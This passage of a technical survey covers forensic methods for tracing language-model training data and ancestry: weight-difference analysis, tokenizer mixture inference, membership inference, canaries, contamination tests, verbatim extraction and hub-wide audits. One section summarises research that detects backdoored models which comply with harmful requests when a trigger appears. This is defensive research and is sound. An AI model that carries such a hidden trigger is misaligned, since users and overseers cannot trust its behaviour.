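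This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one. On models with planted biases, it found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. It needs only the two models' token scores, but the models must share a tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tended to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and Python comments, this produced separate groups for cooking and code. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Such detail could help an examiner because it points to how someone produced the data as well as its subject.

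A third approach is to train the model to report what it was fine-tuned on. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,660 small fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known topic that appeared only after a secret trigger. They then trained a LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these fine-tunes, made it name its topic. On 100 new fine-tunes, answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter, compared with 1.21 without it. The adapter also worked with types of trigger that were absent from its training.

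However, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. The examiner would have to guess what kind of change to look for and then make thousands of training examples for the right base model. That work may be worthwhile for a popular base model with many derivatives, but it is probably too much for a single dispute.

### The leading directions of the weight difference

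Fine-tuning usually affects some of a layer's outputs much more than others. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the largest effects by splitting each matrix of weight differences into its singular directions:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

An input along vᵢ produces an extra output along uᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. For example, if ΔW is [0, 3; 0.1, 0], the input (0, 1) changes the output by (3, 0), while the input (1, 0) changes it by only (0, 0.1). The leading output direction is therefore (1, 0).

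The method keeps the 20 leading output directions from two matrices in each layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a new input if the similarity for any direction falls outside the recorded range.

If n inputs come from the same source, the last one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. For t directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n, which is 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million inputs.

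Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93–100% of conversations that contained the trigger, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. For three models trained to forget certain material, it flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that material.

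An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test directly, but can check which conversations align most strongly with each direction. The researchers did this for three released models (OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) using a million conversations. GPT-5.1 labelled each direction by summarising the ten conversations at either extreme. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

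OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could also compare the labels with samples of the real records. The ranges cover two stages of fine-tuning.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
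| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |

The method found Midjourney prompts, which made up about one record in a thousand, but missed politics, which was far more common. Zhong and Raghunathan reasonably suggest that some data does little to change a model's behaviour. The number of directions for a subject therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the data covers it, and a subject with no directions may still be in the dataset.

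Another problem is that the language model interpreting the results may guess the right dataset from its general knowledge of public datasets rather than from the weights, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out. The chat-only investigators in Minder and colleagues' study are a partial control for this, since they had the same general knowledge and did much worse. An examiner could also give the language model results from an unrelated fine-tune and see whether it names the same dataset.

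### Estimating the number of training examples

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana et al., 2024) estimates how many images someone used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. Smaller datasets produced larger weight differences when the other training settings stayed the same. The paper attributes this to overfitting, which happens faster when the model trains repeatedly on the same few images.

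DSiRe compares the suspect adapter with adapters trained on known numbers of images. For each layer, it finds the known adapter with the most similar singular values and records that adapter's dataset size. Its estimate is the size recorded for the most layers.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct size chosen | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 1.48 images |
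| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 41.8 images |

DSiRe only had to choose between five or six dataset sizes, so these results are less precise than they look. The last set of options did not include 300, so DSiRe could not have given the correct size for an adapter trained on 300 images. The known adapters were also trained with the same recipe as the suspect adapters. On a public hub, the examiner may not know the learning rate or the number of training steps, and both can change the size of the weight difference.

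Ordinary data augmentation also interferes with the estimate. Randomly flipping the training images reduced accuracy on the middle set of options from 86% to 60%. All these tests used image generators, so the error rates don't apply to language models.

### Getting a model to repeat its fine-tuning data

Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. Developers typically introduce these markers during fine-tuning, so a model may associate them with its fine-tuning data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model only the markers that open a user's turn and lets it write the rest. Repeating this many times produces a large set of questions and answers, some of which closely match training records. The method doesn't require the base model, but the examiner must control the exact input, which commercial chat services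 normally prevent.

To find matches, Barbero and colleagues converted each generated text and training record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match. For example, OLMo 2 13B produced a multiple-choice question with the same equation and correct answer as a training record but different wrong answers. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a character-by-character comparison gave only 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that comparing characters would miss at least 90% of the matches.

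Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions and answers, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to predict the questions.

Confirming a match requires a copy of the training data, so the researchers used models whose developers had published theirs. An examiner without the data can compare the output with public datasets that the developer might have used. An exact match to a long, distinctive passage would be good evidence that the model was trained on that text. A similarity of 0.95, the threshold the researchers chose by reading examples, is weaker evidence, especially for standard mathematics questions. An examiner should therefore also measure how often models that were never trained on the dataset reach that threshold.

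Even an exact match may not come from fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat records if similar text had also appeared earlier in training. Comparing the probability of the passage under the base model and the derivative can help, since a large increase suggests that the later training was responsible. (Testing a text that the examiner already has is a separate problem, with its own error rates.)

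### Estimating the pretraining mixture from the tokenizer

The tokenizer can provide evidence about pretraining data, even if the developer has published nothing else. Most language models use a byte-pair encoding tokenizer. To build one, a program splits sample text into bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times and saves the merges in order.

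Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the fact that each merged pair must have been the most common one at that step. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i in the text, and let cᵢ,ₚ be the frequency of pair p in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m next, then

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₘ ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₚ for every other pair p.

Suppose the text is a mixture of English and Python code, with these invented frequencies per thousand pairs:

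| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| i + n | 24 | 18 |
| t + h | 30 | 6 |
| s + e | 14 | 23 |

Let α be the share of English. The frequencies in the mixture are 18 + 6α for "in", 6 + 24α for "th" and 23 − 9α for "se". If the tokenizer merged "in" first, "in" must have been at least as common as "th", so α is at most 2/3. It must also have been at least as common as "se", so α is at least 1/3. If "th" came next, then 6 + 24α ≥ 23 − 9α, which raises the minimum to 17/33. English therefore made up between 52% and 67% of the text.

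Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because the examiner's samples differ from the real data, some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming to find the shares that violate them least.

On tokenizers with known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guessing. For mixtures of five types of English text, such as books and web pages, whose vocabularies overlap more, it was about 1.3 points. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to estimate language shares for tokenizers trained on general web text, the error rose to about 1.7 points. An examiner should expect errors closer to these larger figures, since the developer's exact sources are usually unknown.

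When applied to released tokenizers, the method estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's, and 39% non-English for GPT-4o's. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's list of 100,000, so the analysis covered only the added merges and estimated that the text behind them was 48% non-English.

That figure does not match Llama 3's pretraining data, of which Meta reported that a little over 5% was high-quality non-English text. For the original Llama, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) test whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular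 dataset, with an AUROC of up to 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. This test could also mislead an examiner if the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data.

A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer, so the tokenizer's merges contain no information about the fine-tuning data. The base model may itself reuse a tokenizer from another developer. OLMo and Pythia both reuse the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, so inferring the data mixture from the merges would give the same result for all three models.

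## Testing whether a given text or dataset was in the training data

An author or publisher who suspects that a developer trained on a particular text already has the text, so the examiner doesn't need to recover it. Instead, the examiner tests whether the model predicts the text better than it would have without training on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced this kind of test, called membership inference, for machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), and tried it on classifiers from commercial services run by Google and Amazon. One of their datasets came from hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data can itself reveal something private. Most later papers also treat membership inference as a privacy threat and call each method an attack.

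### The main scores

A membership test computes a score for the text and reports "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds each token on average:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the loss is 1.84. Training on a text lowers its loss, so a low loss is evidence of membership.

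Min-K% uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities. With K = 25, the score in the example is log 0.01, or −4.6. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement called Min-K%++, which first compares each token's log-probability with those of all the other tokens the model could predict at that position.

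Some texts are easy for any model, whether or not it has seen them. A reference model, which did not train on the text, helps to correct for this:

R(x) = L_ref(x) − L(x).

If the reference model assigns the same four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.002, its loss is 2.25 and R is 0.40. The whole difference comes from the rare fourth token, to which the suspect model assigns five times the probability.

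The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. According to Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, the score is

Λ(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x)),

where p_in and p_out are bell curves fitted to the losses of the two groups. Suppose the models trained with the text have an average loss of 2.45, those trained without it average 2.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect model with a loss of 2.44 gets a ratio of about 2. If the examiner had thought there was a 1% chance that the text was in the training data, the chance is now about 2%.

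### A text seen once

Developers typically use each pretraining text only once, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the variety of a large corpus further dilutes each text's influence. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much influence remains. The researchers repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the institute's starting checkpoint, recipe and data order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair would replace some of the original training text. The institute's released model, trained without these insertions, was the reference.

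The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents that the researchers inserted once. An inserted document gained 0.0221 more in log-probability per token than its held-out partner, which makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the standard deviation between pairs was 0.0309, larger than the effect. The AUROC was 0.767, and the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing each score by an estimate of its standard error raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

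An outside examiner would not have such a good reference model. Without a reference model, the AUROC was 0.519 for loss and 0.527 for Min-K%, and no score identified more than 1.6% of the inserted documents.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the reference score detected 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. An examiner could also set a threshold for each source, but would need known non-members from each one.

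The meaning of a positive result also depends on how many of the candidate texts are members. With a detection rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, if half of the candidates are members, 79% of the flagged documents are members. If only one in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the flagged documents are false positives.

Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions, and the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one insertion to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The rates for two or more insertions are rough because each of those groups had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out documents determined the threshold.

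Later training in the same stage removes much of the evidence. Documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. However, the institute's full chat training, including reinforcement learning, preserved 89% of the average effect, so an examiner who has only the chat version of a model loses fairly little evidence, at least with a recipe like this one.

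### Benchmarks that partly measured dates

These results are much worse than those reported in 2023 and 2024, when AUROCs of about 0.8 were common. Many earlier studies used WikiMIA, a set of extracts from Wikipedia articles. As *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) explains, WikiMIA counts articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. These labels are probably right, but the two groups describe different events, so a test can separate them by how familiar the subject is to the model, without detecting whether the model trained on a particular article.

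Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed the problem in 2024 by classifying the texts without using the model. According to Banaei and colleagues, these classifiers beat the best published membership tests on several benchmarks.

Researchers still use such benchmarks, partly because the developers of closed models don't publish their training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the flaw in WikiMIA and adds a harder set that compares old and new versions of the same articles. By contrast, *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) builds a new benchmark from events added to Wikipedia in 2015–2016 and in 2025. The gap of about nine years makes high scores on this benchmark hard to interpret.

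In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences by choosing members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier given only the words could not tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.50). The best of 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models had an average AUROC of 0.68. One of these was among the simplest, comparing the text's loss with how well ordinary compression software can shrink it. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42.

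The 0.68 is still well above what Banaei and colleagues found without a reference model. Part of the difference comes from curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other data. OLMo-Detect also did not match texts for difficulty. A classifier that only counts words can't rule out a difference in difficulty, because a text's predictability also depends on word order.

### Strong tests with many reference models

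Weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that the models contain little evidence to find. To distinguish these explanations, Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on a public collection of web text. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target, far more than an examiner could realistically train for a large model.

When they trained on each text once, with an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

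Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in the training data. Random selection would have given about 500. The scores could be useful for choosing texts to investigate, but more than a quarter of these top-scoring texts were not in the training data. Individual results also changed considerably between training runs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise recommends LiRA for ranking candidates rather than for identifying a few members with certainty.

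The test became very accurate when the researchers trained a model repeatedly on a small dataset. For a model with 140 million weights and about 524,000 training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.604 after one pass through the data to 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after 13. Fine-tuning often resembles this setup more than it resembles pretraining.

### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers often train on them several times. The examiner may also have the base model, which is an ideal reference because it shows how well the weights predicted the text before fine-tuning. Ran and colleagues found that the actual base worked better than other reference models, so tracing a derivative's parent also makes membership tests on the derivative more accurate.

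Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Both models usually do well on easy tokens, so those reveal little. At the remaining positions, the researchers add up the increases in the correct token's log-probability (P) and the decreases (N), and compute

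EZ = P / N.

If fine-tuning changed three such log-probabilities by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method detected 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate and 14.0% at a 0.1% rate. The best earlier method detected 17.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

The type of fine-tuning makes a large difference. This table gives the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate on XSum, a collection of news articles:

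| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA does not reliably hide the data, though. On another news dataset, AG News, the method identified 46.7% of members for a LoRA version of Llama 2 7B. Ran and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 on three datasets for LoRA versions of Llama 2 trained with settings meant to avoid overfitting.

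An examiner who can only query a model may be able to use a quiz to test whether a text was in its training data. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each text into four multiple-choice questions about details that would be hard to guess. Its average AUROC across six fine-tuned models was 0.873. The method classifies a text as training data if the model answers at least two questions correctly. That threshold is too lenient for an accusation, because with four options per question, random guessing would pass 26% of the time.

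As with extracted records, the examiner should also test the base model, in case only the ancestor trained on the text.

### Why a membership score is not proof

All the error rates above come from experiments in which the researchers knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an accuser can't establish such a rate for a commercial model. The relevant false positive rate is

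FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained without x,

where T is the test score and S is the range of scores that counts as a match. Measuring it would mean training the model again many times without the disputed text. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford even one repeat.

Accusers usually estimate the false positive rate by testing other texts that the model can't have seen and counting how many produce a match. Zhang and colleagues object that the rate should be measured across models trained without the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain poem would still give it a loss low enough to count as a match, but none would do so for any of the comparison texts. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the poem is 50%.

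Finding suitable comparison texts is also hard. Texts published after the developer collected the model's training data differ in date from the texts being tested. Choosing texts from just before and just after that cutoff reduces the difference, but then the test covers only a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. An author could compare a published work with unpublished drafts, but drafts usually differ in quality from the final version.

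Publishing a text changes what other people write, so even perfectly matched drafts would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to a page about Harry Potter than to the same page with the name changed to Leo Osborne.

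Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows how large these errors can be. Training on some arXiv papers raised the log-probability of papers the model had never seen by 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 gained from training on a specific paper. Someone who compared an unseen arXiv paper with unseen Wikipedia pages could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence of membership. The researchers' standardised score can't be read as an ordinary z-score, because a normal 1% cutoff would have wrongly flagged 48% of the non-members.

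Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag both a true member of the training data and texts or images close to it. In court, an accused developer could show the judge these false positives to discredit the whole test.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for closed models and most released ones, but weaker when the developer has published the full training recipe and data. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the exact reference. Few developers release enough information to train such a model, so a high membership score on an ordinary open-weight model is a reason to investigate further but a weak basis for an accusation on its own.

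### Random canaries

A data owner can avoid the problem by planting a canary before publication. A canary is a string that the owner picks at random from a list of equally likely candidates and hides in a document, for example in the part of a web page that browsers do not display. To test a model later, the owner computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks the candidates by loss.

If the published string ranks first among 1,000 candidates, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. In general, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N candidates is

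p ≤ k / N.

For any model, at most k strings can occupy the top k places. If the model wasn't trained on the canary, the owner's random choice is independent of the ranking, so the chance that the owner picked one of those strings is at most k/N. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the training data, the model's design or the behaviour of other models.

The string should look meaningless so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The owner also has to be able to prove which string they chose and what the alternatives were. They can do this by publishing a dated hash of both, as for a planted fingerprint.

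One canary in one document may leave too little evidence to detect, so an owner with many documents can put a different random string in each and pool the ranks. Suppose the published strings in 200 articles rank at the 45th percentile on average, where 0 is the best. If the model had not been trained on them, the average should be close to the 50th percentile, with a standard error of about 2 points. The difference has a p-value of about 0.007, even though few of the articles would be convincing on their own.

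A developer can defeat a canary by removing hidden text from web pages, and ordinary data cleaning might do this anyway, so a poor rank is weak evidence that the developer did not use the documents. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked text as proof, because its secret key is random too.

### Order tests on benchmark files

Owners of existing files can sometimes use randomness that is already there. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, since a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Benchmark authors often publish their questions in one arbitrary order. Oren, Meister and colleagues use this order in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2023). (It is the order within a single file, unlike the order of a whole training run, which can help to trace ancestry.)

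1. Put the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and compute the log-probability of each new sequence.
3. Count how many shuffled sequences the model finds at least as likely as the published one, and use the add-one formula for the p-value.

If a file is too long for the model's context, the examiner can split it into blocks, shuffle the questions within each block and combine the results.

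The test is sound only if the published order is arbitrary. Questions that run from easy to hard, or that follow the chapters of a textbook, may be more predictable in their original order even to a model that never trained on them. An examiner who didn't create the file should therefore find out how the questions were ordered.

A low p-value shows that the model learned something from a copy of the file in its published order. The test can miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions, stored each one as a separate document or paraphrased them. It also can't show which questions the model saw.

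### Dataset inference

Testing a whole dataset can work even if each text in it gives only a weak signal. The examiner compares documents the developer may have trained on with held-out documents from the same source, and checks whether the first group has higher membership scores on average.

For matched pairs, let d be the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05 is about

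N = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

With d = 0.71, N is 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. Banaei and colleagues obtained these figures for documents inserted once:

| Reference model | d | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint from before the stage | 0.27 | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, different order | 0.68 | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |

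A serious accusation would need stronger evidence. By the same calculation, having a 95% chance of getting a p-value below 0.001 requires about 45 pairs with the best reference and 310 with the weakest. A publisher or a large website could still supply that many.

Testing more documents doesn't help if the published articles would be slightly easier to predict than the held-out ones even without training on them, because a larger sample only makes that difference look more significant. The best design is to divide similar documents at random before publishing any, and keep one group private. An owner who has already published everything can't do this. Maini, Jia and colleagues, who developed dataset inference for language models, suggested using unpublished drafts as the held-out group, but Zhang and colleagues criticise this proposal.

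Even after a random division, other people can quote and discuss the published group. If a developer removed a newspaper's articles but trained on blogs that quoted them at length, the test might correctly detect the newspaper's text but misidentify its source. Random strings that nobody quotes therefore give cleaner evidence than randomly chosen articles.

### Verbatim extraction

Many plaintiffs rely on the more direct evidence that a model can reproduce their work. Researchers say a model has memorised a text if training on it affected the weights strongly enough for the model to generate it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text.

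A common test gives the model 50 tokens of the text and measures how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. The examiner doesn't have to generate anything, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i from 51 to 100.

If each token has a probability of 0.99, q is about 0.61, so the model would produce the passage more often than not. At 0.9 per token, q is about 0.005, or one in 194. At 0.5, q is less than one in 10¹⁵.

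The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 90% chance, an examiner would need two or three attempts in the first case and about 450 in the second. Settings that raise the probability of the most likely tokens can change these numbers greatly, so the examiner should report the settings with the result.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of measurement to books. Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Whether a language model stores its training data therefore depends on the model and the book, and general claims either way are too simple.

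Extraction avoids most of the uncertainty about false positives, because a model that had never seen a distinctive 50-token passage would have almost no chance of writing it word for word. Zhang and colleagues say the passage should be long, hard to guess, and not already in the prompt. A list of the months or a standard legal notice would prove nothing. Even a good match doesn't identify the copy the developer used. A famous page of a novel might come from fan sites, while a match across most of a little-quoted book points more strongly to the book itself.

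Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that the developer did not use it. Hayes and colleagues found that none of the texts LiRA most confidently identified as members could be extracted with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership tests and extraction evidently detect different effects of training.

### When weights count as a copy

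Extraction also matters to whether the weights of a model that can reproduce a book contain a copy of it, a legal question separate from whether training was lawful. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, note that copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of that work.

They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current American law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the cases they discuss, including Kadrey v. Meta, but had no clients as of July 2026.

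In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether a model is or contains a copy of works it was trained on. A court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of pictures owned by Getty Images. The cases involved different models and kinds of work, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict on the facts. American courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote, although some had rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

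The probabilities from an extraction experiment could become important evidence under a functional test. A passage that appears in two or three attempts seems easy to extract, unlike one that takes 230,000. Courts would have to decide how to treat the cases in between, and whether it matters that a user needs the first 50 tokens of the book to get the next 50.

Someone who quantizes Llama 3.1 70B and uploads the result may pass on whatever the base model memorised, even though they had no part in the original training. If the weights count as a copy of a novel, a rights holder could argue that each such upload distributes another copy. An examiner would have to repeat the extraction test on the derived model, since fine-tuning or heavy compression may have made the memorised text harder to extract.

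## Auditing derivative models across a public hub

Most disputes over copied models begin with one suspected copy. A hub operator, a regulator or a large company might instead want to screen thousands of models without prior suspicion. The same tests apply, but small error rates matter much more, and the examiner has to decide which models justify the resource-intensive tests.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, collected 2,942,466 public model records, of which 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. At modelDNA's speed of about two minutes per model, one computer would need 11 years to scan all of them, or four and a half months to scan only those with more than 100 downloads. Twenty computers could scan the smaller group in a week. It is sensible to screen the most downloaded models first, although a little-used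 model can be the parent of a popular one.

Metadata reduces the work further when it names a model's parent, because the examiner can start with a single comparison against that parent. Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had a base-model tag and 7.1% named a training dataset. If no parent is declared, the examiner has to search many candidates, which is slower and produces more false matches.

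Erfan and colleagues also generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation, for each of the 97,940 models. The required fields were always complete, but much of the AI-specific information was missing. Because the software fills in the inventory from the uploader's statements, even a complete inventory can list the wrong parent model.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

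A reasonable order of work is:

1. Read the metadata and model card. Separate the models with a declared parent from those whose developers claim to have trained them from scratch and those with no information.
2. Compare file hashes and tensor headers with known releases. If all the weight files match, the examiner can stop, unless the dispute is about who had the files first.
3. Scan a sample of the weights against a reference database. If the scan works properly and finds nothing, record "no match among the models tested" and stop. If the tool can't read the weights or align the layers, record "not tested".
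4. For each strong candidate, compare the full weights. Use an independence test if the architectures match, or a method that tolerates changes of shape if they don't.
5. If the models are related but the claim is about a particular parent, check dates, compare siblings and look for features that only the alleged parent has.
6. Ask the developer for training logs and early checkpoints before publishing an accusation.

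The examiner should escalate an untested or borderline model if a mistake would have serious consequences, for example because a hospital uses it. Otherwise, the examiner can reasonably leave the case unresolved. modelDNA has separate verdicts for "no match" and "insufficient" evidence, and an audit should count them separately.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit follows a similar order, but its shortcuts need care in a large audit. It can report a "Confirmed Match" from the configuration alone, which is useful for choosing candidates but should not end an examination. Its database scan also compares the suspect only with reference models in the same size group or an adjacent one. The groups are up to 1 billion weights, 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 40 billion, and above 40 billion. If someone pruned a 70-billion-weight model to 8 billion weights, the scan would never compare the two.

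### False positives in a large search

Suppose an examiner screens 1,000 models whose developers claim to have trained them from scratch, and 50 of the models are derivatives. A test that detects 95% of derivatives will flag 47.5 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 models, it will produce 9.5 false positives on average, so about 83% of the flags will be right.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

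odds after a flag = odds before the test × s/q,

where s is the detection rate and q is the false positive rate. The odds before the test are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The ratio s/q is 95, so the odds after a flag are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1. If only five of the 1,000 models were derivatives, the same test would be right in about a third of its flags. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the mistake of ignoring these starting odds, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged model has a 99% chance of being a derivative.

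The calculation also changes if the 1% applies to each comparison instead of each model. A scan compares every suspect with many bases. If e is the false positive rate per comparison and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in n comparisons is

E = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With modelDNA's 37 reference models and e = 0.01, E is 31%. The table shows the effect on the 1,000-model audit.

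| False positive rate | Derivatives flagged | Other models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per model | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 1% per comparison | 47.5 | 295 | 14% |
| 0.027% per comparison | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |

To keep the rate at 1% per model, the test can make only one error in about 3,700 comparisons.

Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, apply the same formula to matching cut wires with wire cutters and to searching forensic databases. They calculate that a search of 1,000 entries needs an error rate of about one in 10,000 per comparison to keep the chance of a false match below 10%. They also cite Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombing because the fingerprint database was so large that it contained an unusually close match.

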